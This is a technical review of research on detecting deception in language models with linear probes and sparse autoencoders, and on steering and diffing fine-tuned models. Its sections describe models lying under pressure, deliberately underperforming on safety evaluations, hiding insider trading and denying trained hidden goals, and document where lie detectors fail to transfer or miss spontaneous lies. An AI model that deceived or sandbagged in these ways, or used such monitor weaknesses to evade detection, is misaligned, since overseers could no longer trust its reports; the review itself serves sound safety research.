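Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested probes on more varied deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They adapted the honest and dishonest instructions of Zou and colleagues, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. A prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and is followed by a factual statement presented as the model's own. A logistic regression is trained to predict from the model's activations which of the two prompts preceded the statement. The training data leave out the last five tokens of each statement. They include "The blue whale is the", for example, but not the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the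 probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on scenarios that included a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. They reported that the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 and caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a mistake in how the second figure was calculated. The probe classifies a response by its average token score, but the released code set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary responses. Setting the threshold from the ordinary responses' averages instead lowered recall on the role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. One possible reason is that short responses contribute few tokens to the pool, so short, honest responses with high averages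 may have had little effect on the original threshold. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

The bigger problem is that the probes transfer poorly to new datasets. Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets, where the mean AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, in which the model contradicts facts under pressure that it otherwise gets right, the AUROC was 0.374. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

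They then trained probes with 57 other pairs of honest and dishonest prompts. The choice of prompts explained about 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer less than 3%. The best pair for general use raised the mean AUROC only to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. However, they picked those pairs after seeing the test results, so a practitioner should expect a lower score.

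Activations often contain the information a probe needs to transfer to new datasets. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios. These probes scored between 0.61 and 0.87 on three other datasets, while probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. They then reduced the role-playing activations to their 100 leading principal components and searched for a small subset that transferred well. A probe trained only on role-playing data, using 8 to 15 components, scored nearly as well as the probes trained on the target datasets.

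That search used labels from the target data, which a practitioner facing a new kind of lie wouldn't have. As an alternative, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each component and rate how well it would generalise. Keeping the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that concealed insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. Supporters of SAEs had hoped that readable latents would help filter out spurious cues in this way, and here principal components, which take almost no compute to find, partly served that purpose.

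### Raw activations and SAE latents on four kinds of lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published *Liars' Bench* in November 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains seven datasets, with a total of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, defined as what the model consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions performed near chance on most of the datasets.

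Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of the datasets to compare SAE latents with raw activations:

- In the convincing game, the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In gender secret, a model fine-tuned to assume the user's gender denies knowing it.
- In harm-pressure choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question that it can answer correctly.
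- In harm-pressure knowledge report, the model denies knowing the answer to such a question.

They took activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 entries at the same layer. They trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. To estimate the best achievable score, they also trained a probe on half of each test dataset and tested it on the other half. The AUROCs were as follows.

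| Kind of lie | Logistic regression: raw / SAE | Difference of means: raw / SAE | Trained on the same dataset: raw / SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

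The logistic regression scores are close, but on three datasets neither probe is useful, so the tie there isn't evidence that the two detect lies equally well. It does show that switching to SAE latents did not fix the failure to transfer, which was one of the reasons for expecting SAEs to help. The two probes might not tie if they were trained on better data. When DeepMind tested probes for harmful intent, the information lost by the SAE mattered only once the probe itself transferred well.

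The scores in the last column are more informative about the SAE, because those probes mostly worked. Probes on raw activations and on SAE latents scored within 0.03 of each other on every dataset, so the SAE seems to have kept most of the linearly readable information. Moustafa and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance, and they used SAE latents at only one layer. Someone choosing between the methods on this evidence would have no reason to use an SAE.

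The last column overstates how much better training data would help. First, those probes used a different token. Moustafa and colleagues appended a question asking whether the last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and used the activation there. Second, a probe trained on labels from the same dataset can learn quirks in how that dataset's lies are worded. Even so, the ceilings were higher on Mistral Small 3.1, one of the four models whose lies are in the benchmark, at 1.00, 1.00, 0.82 and 0.95 at a similar depth. Gemma 2 is not one of the four, so its activations apparently came from lies that other models had told, which may have made them harder to detect.

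Incorrect labels may also lower the scores on harm-pressure choice. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers that the dataset treats as correct for Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with those answers in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77.

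Difference of means was among the weaker probes, although it did as well as any method in AxBench. On the convincing game with Mistral's deeper layer, it scored 0.44, while logistic regression scored 0.84. Moustafa and colleagues think that the two class averages discard too much useful information. Based on the earlier theory, this may be because the difference between the averages also picks up differences in length or style, and a few high-variance coordinates can dominate the score. Logistic regression can give such coordinates less weight. Difference of means improved from 0.53 to 0.63 with SAE latents, which is consistent with this explanation because the SAE changes the scale of everything in the activation, but nobody has tested it directly. On the other three datasets, all the transferred probes did so poorly that their ranking is not very informative.

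### Why some scores are below chance

On harm-pressure knowledge report, logistic regression scored 0.14 and 0.13 at the two layers of Mistral that Moustafa and colleagues tested, which means the probes ranked honest answers above lies much more often than chance. Reversing the sign would give about 0.87, but researchers would need labelled lies of this kind to know that the sign is wrong, and the reversed probe would then fail on the convincing game.

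Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. Al Zami and colleagues give evidence that the wording of the answers is a simpler explanation. In the answers from Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing something, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations, and a detector that ranks every denial *lowest* has an AUROC of 0.084. A probe trained on confident fabrications could easily learn to give low scores to replies that claim little knowledge, and it would fail here regardless of how the model represents honesty.

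The result also depends heavily on the layer. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama and 0.936 at layer 40. The higher score is weak evidence that the probe works, because 2.5% of random directions at that layer scored above 0.926, and the probe caught none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

Al Zami and colleagues removed the effect of wording by selecting the 78 lies and 112 honest answers that used exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They then built a difference-of-means direction for this kind of lie by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, each followed by the same prewritten denial. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama, where 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733. It also beat the random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly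 on Qwen 2.5, but not on Gemma 3, which had only 34 lies to test.

A simple direction can detect some of the difference between a lie and an honest answer with the same wording if its contrast set isolates what the model knows. This direction was not clearly better than the ordinary deception probe, which scored 0.779 on the same Llama answers. The lies and honest answers followed different questions, so either detector may have responded partly to the questions.

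### SAE latents labelled as deception

Another way to look for lies is to search an SAE's latent descriptions for ones about deception and check whether those latents fire. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game in which a player with a secret role does better by lying about it. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In Gemma 2, latents described as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related latents up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying.

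These latents may respond to text *about* deception, such as a story of betrayal, rather than to deception itself. A player who falsely claims to be on the other team doesn't mention deceiving anyone. Choosing a latent by its description also worked badly in AxBench, even for ordinary topics.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the latents' descriptions. They gave Llama models 149 insider-trading prompts and compared the SAE activations for responses that made the trade with those for refusals. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. But the latents that differed most had descriptions such as "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions", and making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it. They did not compare the latents with a linear probe or test them on new scenarios, and some models in the game had as few as two trials.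 The study is good evidence against trusting the descriptions, but much weaker evidence about what the latents can do.

Some SAE latents respond to instructions to lie. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) identifies such latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B by comparing activations under truthful and deceptive instructions. This comparison requires a contrast set, the same kind of data needed to compute a difference of means.

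An SAE can also help researchers examine a trained probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks the latents of Gemma 2 9B once by how closely they match a lie probe's direction and once by how strongly they influence the model's true-or-false answer. Only 22 latents are in the top 200 of both lists. That is about nine times as many as expected by chance, but most of the latents that best match the probe are not among those that most influence the answer, so the probe's direction would be a doubtful choice for steering.

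### Newer models and broader training data

Lie probes still work on newer models when a prompt induces the lies. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, using 64 prompts that induced lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84, where balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. It tended to do better on more capable models. *Rift* (2026) reports even better transfer for instructed lies in models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. A linear probe trained on English lies perfectly ranked lies above honest answers in four other languages.

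A detector that catches instructed lies can still miss spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector for Llama 3.3 70B with an overall AUROC of 0.98. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses in its test were spontaneous, and the detector flagged 2% of those 122. The spontaneous lies were subtle, so the low rate may partly reflect a harder task. But a high overall score can hide this failure when most of the lies in the test set are instructed.

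Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to keep a secret, such as a habit of inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. On these, the median balanced accuracy of Apollo's probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a large part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the data. A probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the lies had been selected using that same reasoning.

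In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) returned to this setting with far more training data, using 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, usually one a reader could identify from the conversation or from common knowledge. They tested on two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and left out the models' reasoning. Their best-known result comes from a small transformer that reads raw activations across several layers and many tokens. It separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

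The activations therefore contained usable evidence of these trained lies, and finding it did not require an SAE. More varied training data does not guarantee such a result. Moustafa and colleagues combined fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in one training set of 1,000 examples, and this mixture was not the best choice for any of their four datasets.

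## Experiments on steering model behaviour

Steering is meant to change a model's behaviour, whereas a detector only flags things like lies or dangerous requests. In AxBench, difference of means steered models better than SAE latents did, but asking for the same change in the prompt worked far better than either. SAEs have done better in some later studies, especially those that use labelled examples to choose many latents and combine them into one direction.

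### How AxBench scores steering

Wu and colleagues tested steering on the same concepts they had used for detection. For each concept, they drew ten instructions from a standard collection of user requests, without regard to the concept. The model answered in up to 128 tokens while the researchers added the concept's direction to its activations. GPT-4o mini then gave each reply a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

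$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen scored replies in the same way. When they steered Gemma 2 9B towards China and asked it for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. The reply got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction. The 0 made its overall score 0, although the ordinary average of the three ratings is 1. When they steered the model towards alcohol and asked for the French for "good evening", it answered correctly and added a warning about excessive drinking. That reply got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

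In AxBench, stronger steering always made replies follow the instruction less well, whichever method supplied the direction. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for every combination of method and concept, picked the strength that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

### Results in AxBench

The table gives each method's mean score over the four settings. It also gives the share of concepts on which the method beat an SAE latent chosen by its description, with ties counted as half a win.

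| Method | Mean score (0 to 2) | Win rate against the SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | – |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| LAT | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% |

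Of the methods in AxBench that add a single direction, only difference of means and ReFT-r1 steered better than the SAE latent. LAT, PCA and the linear probe all did worse, so the benchmark does not show that simple linear methods in general beat SAEs at steering. The probe is last in this table even though it was one of the best detectors in AxBench, which fits the theory that a probe's weights partly serve to cancel noise.

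Difference of means scored modestly higher than sparse autoencoders, mostly at the earlier layer of each model. It scored 0.297 against 0.177 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, but only 0.158 against 0.140 at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, where it scored higher on 52% of concepts. Both methods scored poorly in absolute terms. For example, a method would average about 0.24 if one reply in six scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

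Using labels to choose the SAE latent did not improve steering, although it had greatly improved detection. A latent can respond reliably to a concept without making the model write about it. Clamping the latent, as Templeton and colleagues had done, worked less well than adding its direction, averaging 0.088 against 0.165.

ReFT-r1 shows that steering with one direction does not have to produce such low scores. Difference of means and the probe compute their directions only from recorded activations, without using what the model writes after steering. ReFT-r1 instead trains its direction so that adding it makes the model more likely to write the example responses that contain the concept. During training, the amount added depends on how strongly the direction detects the concept in the text, so the same direction has to both detect the concept and steer the model. ReFT-r1 uses the same kind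 of labelled examples as difference of means but needs more compute, because each training step runs the model.

The directions that Wu and colleagues generated from descriptions alone also steered better than SAE latents. They scored 0.415 and 0.466 in the two settings tested, against 0.151 and 0.191 for the latents.

For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction to include the concept even where it seemed out of place, and put this instruction before each request. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while difference of means scored about 0.24 on both. Prompting has an obvious advantage here because Google trained these models to follow instructions. Better instruction-following clearly helps prompting and may not help steering at all, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

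AxBench mostly measures whether a method can insert a topic into an unrelated answer. Its scores may not predict whether the method can change how a model answers, for example so that it flatters users less.

### Better ways to choose latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in a 2025 paper, *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*, that AxBench's SAE latents were badly chosen. They select latents with an "output score", which is based on how intervening on a latent changes the model's next-token predictions. This addresses the weakness in AxBench's label-based selection, which only considered what made a latent fire.

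Jørgensen and Hansen used the output score as one step in a longer procedure, applied to Gemma 2 9B and posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums:

- For every latent, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which it fired.
- They treated a share above some cut-off as a prediction that the post had a particular tag, such as "baseball", and scored the predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is.
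- They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag.

On several forums, the resulting latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored about 0.6 on this model. Prompting still worked better. The output score accounted for only a modest part of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their original descriptions, and these scored about as poorly as in AxBench, so rerunning the benchmark doesn't alone explain the improvement. Their intervention method probably doesn't explain it either, because they clamped their latents. They tuned the procedure at layer 32 on seven of the forums, and it also worked at layer 17, which they had held out.

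The result shows that some SAE latents steer much better than the AxBench average, but not that SAEs steer better than simple linear methods, despite the paper's title. The procedure starts from the latents and keeps the tags that match them best, so the test includes only concepts for which the SAE has a good latent. AxBench also took its concepts from an SAE's list, but it kept the poor matches. A user who starts with their own concept may find that the SAE has no good latent for it.

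The baselines are also a problem, because Jørgensen and Hansen reran only prompting and the SAE. The scores for LoRA and difference of means come from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than most automatic descriptions, and prompting itself scored higher on them, so LoRA and difference of means might have improved too. There is some evidence that easier concepts don't fully explain the SAE's improvement, since its latents nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, which they had not done with the original descriptions. But the tagged posts already form a contrast set for every tag, so a difference of means computed from them would have been easy to add and much more informative than the AxBench scores.

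Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, and they present tuning the strength for each latent as an improvement. But the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for each concept, so the two studies differ less than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. Their tuning was still more thorough. They tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions per latent and averaged over repeated splits, which made them less likely to pick a poor strength by chance than AxBench, which used five instructions.

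The researchers could not get the procedure to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and expect it to be more useful for checking what a latent represents than for controlling products.

Their examples also raise doubts about the automatic judge. Steered with a latent for ornithology, the model wrote that Walt Disney began life as a "mousey-looking bird" and grew up among finches. The judge gave this 0 for the concept, which made the overall score 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave some replies higher scores than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge's scores were biased towards one steering method.

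### One latent against an activation difference

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared steering directions from the two methods on the same formatting and maths tasks. The formatting tasks used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and contrasted prompts with and without an instruction such as "use only lower case". The maths tasks used the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and contrasted prompts with and without eight worked examples. For the activation difference direction, Xie averaged the differences in activations. For the sparse autoencoder direction, Xie listed the latents most active at the last token of each kind of prompt and kept those that appeared only when the instruction or worked examples were present.

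The steered prompts did not contain the instruction or the examples. The figures below are percentages of correct replies. For maths, a reply counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

| Task | Activation difference | One SAE latent | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6 | 43.9 | 67.1 (adding "JSON") |
| Lower case | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 (full instruction) |
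| Upper case | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 (full instruction) |
| GSM8K maths, 2B model | 13.0 | 18.9 | 18.4 (adding "Since") |
| GSM8K maths, 9B model | 58.7 | 52.2 | 58.2 (adding "First") |
| SVAMP maths, 9B model | 56.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 (adding "to") |

Which method worked better depended on the task. The activation difference did much better on JSON, and the two methods did about equally well at making the model answer in ten other languages. On maths, the SAE latent did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

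The SAE's maths results look less impressive next to the last column, where adding a single word to the end of the prompt gave almost the same accuracy as steering with the SAE latent. The same was true of the activation difference. It consistently made the 9B model begin its reply with "First", and adding that word by hand gave nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K. Xie also made the steering fade over the first eight or nine tokens, because a constant push produced replies such as "Since Since Since". The maths comparison may therefore largely reflect which opening word each direction happens to produce. On SVAMP, opening with "First" made the model less accurate than no steering. Eight worked examples in the prompt beat both kinds of steering on every dataset.

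The latents' descriptions were of little use in predicting their effects. The latent that worked for upper-case text was described as relating to rules and conditions in user agreements, and the description of one of the lower-case latents seemed to concern audio. Of three latents described as related to JSON, one produced valid output 43.9% of the time, one 25.6% and one never. When the instruction was to include a particular word, nearly the same latents were active with and without the instruction, so the method had no latent to select.

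### Combining many latents

Because of feature splitting, a single latent may cover only part of a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studies methods that combine a hundred or more latents into one vector. These methods score each latent by how differently it activates on the two sides of a contrast set, then add up the directions of the highest-scoring latents, weighting each direction by its latent's average activation.

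The result is closely related to difference of means. Suppose a researcher keeps every latent and weights its direction $d_j$ by the difference between its average strengths on the two sides. The vector is then

$$v = \sum_j \left(\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}\right) d_j ,$$

which is exactly the difference of means computed on the SAE's reconstructions instead of on the original activations. Keeping only some of the latents removes parts of that difference. Used in this way, the SAE works as a filter on a direction that comes from labels, and the labels are as necessary as before.

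Liu and colleagues compared four scoring rules, each with and without a step they devised that adds latents whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. The tasks were reducing toxic language, changing sentiment, and controlling whether the model relies on its prompt or its training when the two conflict. The table gives success rates in percent, with the range over all eight SAE variants in the last column.

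| Model and task | No steering | Difference of means | Linear probe | SAE variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, conflicting knowledge | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5–71.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1–66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3–85.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, conflicting knowledge | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5–60.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4–50.5 |
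| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3–75.5 |

All eight SAE variants beat difference of means in five of the six rows, and none did in the sixth. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that an SAE can improve steering, because the result doesn't depend on choosing the best variant afterwards. However, some of the improvements are small, and the SAE-steered text was usually a little less fluent. Steering more strongly with difference of means might have produced a similar improvement with a similar loss of fluency.

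The linear probe also beat difference of means in four of the six rows, although it had steered much worse in AxBench. On Gemma, however, the probe had almost no effect on toxicity or conflicting knowledge, so it was the less reliable of the two methods.

Steering with a combination of latents loses much of the readability that made SAEs attractive. Of the five latents that one rule ranked highest for reducing toxicity in Gemma, two concerned anger and vulgar language, while the other three had descriptions about art and design, relationships, and medical test results. The rankings were also not very good at finding useful latents. When Liu and colleagues replaced the lower half of a set of 100 latents with random ones ranked between 50th and 150th, some of the new sets steered better than the original.

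Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, takes a more mathematical approach to choosing latents, based on how often they fire. If a latent fires with probability $p_A$ in text that has the desired behaviour and $p_B$ in the text to be steered, the method measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$j = H\!\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A) + H(p_B)}{2},$$

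where $H(p)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of an event with probability $p$. The divergence is the information that one observation of the latent gives about which kind of text it came from. It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.15 bits when they are 0.5 and 0.1. The algorithm adds latents to the steering vector one at a time. It chooses whichever one should most reduce the total divergence, and excludes latents that would push the activations too far from ordinary text.

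Morise asked models to write a question about a given topic and steered them towards one of seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or evidence. On Gemma 2 9B, the method beat a prompt that asked for the right kind of question in five of the seven cases. In AxBench, no method that adds a single direction had beaten prompting on average. But each steering result in Morise is the best from 34 combinations of steering strength and limit on divergence from ordinary text, while the prompt was fixed, so the comparison favours steering. The method also learned from thousands of example questions of each kind. Morise's steering baseline was another SAE method, so the experiment doesn't show how well a difference of means from the same examples would have performed.

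### Directions that mix several effects

Steering can have its intended effect and also change other behaviour. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) cites two cases from earlier work. Steering with a direction for happiness made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias increased a model's age bias. The second case came from Anthropic's work with SAEs, so using an SAE does not eliminate these side effects.

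Hiramatsu and colleagues tried to split a difference of means into its components. They paired each activation from one side of a contrast set with the most similar activation from the other side and subtracted, which gave thousands of difference vectors. They then trained an SAE with only 16 latents on these vectors. One contrast set compared medical answers with general ones, and the other compared unsafe answers with safe ones. They used two layers each of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which gave eight combinations of contrast set and model layer.

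To measure how consistent a direction's effect was, they used it to steer replies to 128 unrelated instructions and had a language model name the main concept the steering had introduced in each reply. The score is the average similarity between those concepts. A high score means the direction has much the same effect whatever the prompt, but that effect may not be the one the researcher wanted.

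The SAE's directions scored higher on average than the difference of means in seven of the eight pairs. On medical text with Llama at the earlier layer, for example, they averaged 0.455, compared with 0.176 for the difference of means. However, these averages included only SAE directions that language models had judged relevant to the dataset, distinct from one another and reliable in their effects. The difference of means was not filtered in this way.

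Hiramatsu and colleagues tested how much the filter contributed by replacing the SAE's 16 directions with 16 randomly chosen individual difference vectors. Across all eight pairs, 13 random vectors passed the filter, compared with 36 SAE directions. At least one random vector passed in seven pairs, and in five of those seven, the random vectors that passed beat the difference of means. The SAE's directions beat the random ones in six of the seven, so the SAE did add something, but a good part of its apparent advantage came from the filter.

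Singular value decomposition (SVD), a linear method much like PCA, did about as well as the SAE when each was limited to 16 dimensions, and scored higher in five of the eight pairs. The SAE did better when Hiramatsu and colleagues allowed more dimensions. With 128 dimensions, on the unsafe-answer data at one layer of Qwen, 33 SAE directions passed the filter, compared with 11 SVD directions, and the SAE directions were more specific. An SAE may therefore be worth training for a detailed breakdown of a contrast set, while SVD is a sensible first attempt at a coarse one.

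### Evidence on safety behaviours

Reducing toxic language is the most direct safety test in these comparisons. Combinations of SAE latents did better on it than difference of means, by 4 to 17 percentage points on Llama 2 7B but only 0.5 to 5 on Gemma 2 2B. Research published in 2024 linked refusal in chat models to a single direction, which suggests that some safety behaviours may be simple enough for one vector to influence.

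The evidence is thinner for sycophancy, persona traits and honesty. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite work in which differences of means changed how sycophantic or "evil" a model's persona was, but that shows only that the simple method can work. Xie and Liu and colleagues compared it with SAE latents, but not on any of these behaviours. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried and failed to stop a model from lying, but they used latents chosen by their descriptions, and latents chosen this way had already steered poorly in AxBench. A fair test would build both kinds of vector from the same honest and dishonest examples, tune both equally, and check that the model still answers ordinary questions correctly.

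## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

SAEs seemed well suited to auditing because an auditor has no labelled examples of an unknown problem. But the auditor often has an earlier version of the model. Companies usually build a chatbot by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller and more specific set of texts, and this stage may introduce an unwanted behaviour. Researchers call the comparison of the two versions model diffing. The auditor can run both versions on the same texts and label each activation by the model that produced it, which creates a contrast set without labelling any texts by hand.

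### Crosscoders

The most elaborate tool for this job is the crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. It is an SAE trained on both models at once. It has to rebuild the base model's activation and the fine-tuned model's activation from a single list of latents $z$. In the notation of Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, slightly adapted,

$$z = \text{BatchTopK}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left(W^{\text{base}}_{\text{enc}} h^{\text{base}} + W^{\text{ft}}_{\text{enc}} h^{\text{ft}}\right)\right), \qquad \hat h^{\text{base}} = W^{\text{base}}_{\text{dec}}\, z, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = W^{\text{ft}}_{\text{dec}}\, z .$$

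BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so that about $K$ latents are active per token. Each latent has one decoder direction for each model, and their relative lengths show which model uses it:

$$r_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert} .$$

A latent has a value of 0.5 if both models use it equally and 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses it. Ideally, a few latents will have values near 1, and an auditor will learn what fine-tuning added by reading them.

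Kassem and colleagues argue that the crosscoder's training objective discourages latents that capture the effect of narrow fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning changes the activations only slightly, so a latent that captures the change barely reduces the reconstruction error. For a small model with a planted flaw, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the difference between the two versions was 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance, depending on the layer. Because the number of active latents is limited, the crosscoder can reduce the error more by using them for what the models share. A change that is the same on every token may not need a latent at all, because SAE decoders usually include a constant term. If each model's decoder has its own, those two terms can absorb the change.

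### Averaging the difference

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did without a dictionary. They ran both versions of a model on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each position $j$ in the middle layer, they averaged the difference:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\right).$$

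This method takes a difference of means between two models instead of between two kinds of text. Both models are given the same texts, so the groups can't differ in topic, length or style, which is the usual weakness of a contrast set. Averaging over 10,000 texts also reduces variation that is independent across texts by a factor of 100, so even a small constant shift is detectable.

Minder and colleagues then turned the vector into words. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's output weights to the vector to show which tokens the vector favours. Another, Patchscope, inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt that repeats words, and records which word the model predicts next. They also had the fine-tuned model answer 20 unrelated prompts while they steered it with the vector as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent. A model trained on risky financial advice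 started promoting high-growth stocks when it was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

They tested 33 models that researchers had deliberately trained to have some unusual property, starting from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about how to bake a cake. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also makes a model misbehave more widely (emergent misalignment). Six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training data.

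To test whether this would help an auditor, Minder and colleagues had GPT-5 investigate each model. They gave it the token lists and the steered answers, and let it send a limited number of prompts to both versions. The comparison agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts instead. A second language model graded each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. A 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required specifics.

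| What the agent saw | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged difference | 5 | 91% of models | 30% |
| Averaged difference | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

So an agent that had the average but couldn't ask any questions did far better than one that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the average. But the baselines could only chat with the model, so the experiment gives little evidence about how an SAE would have done.

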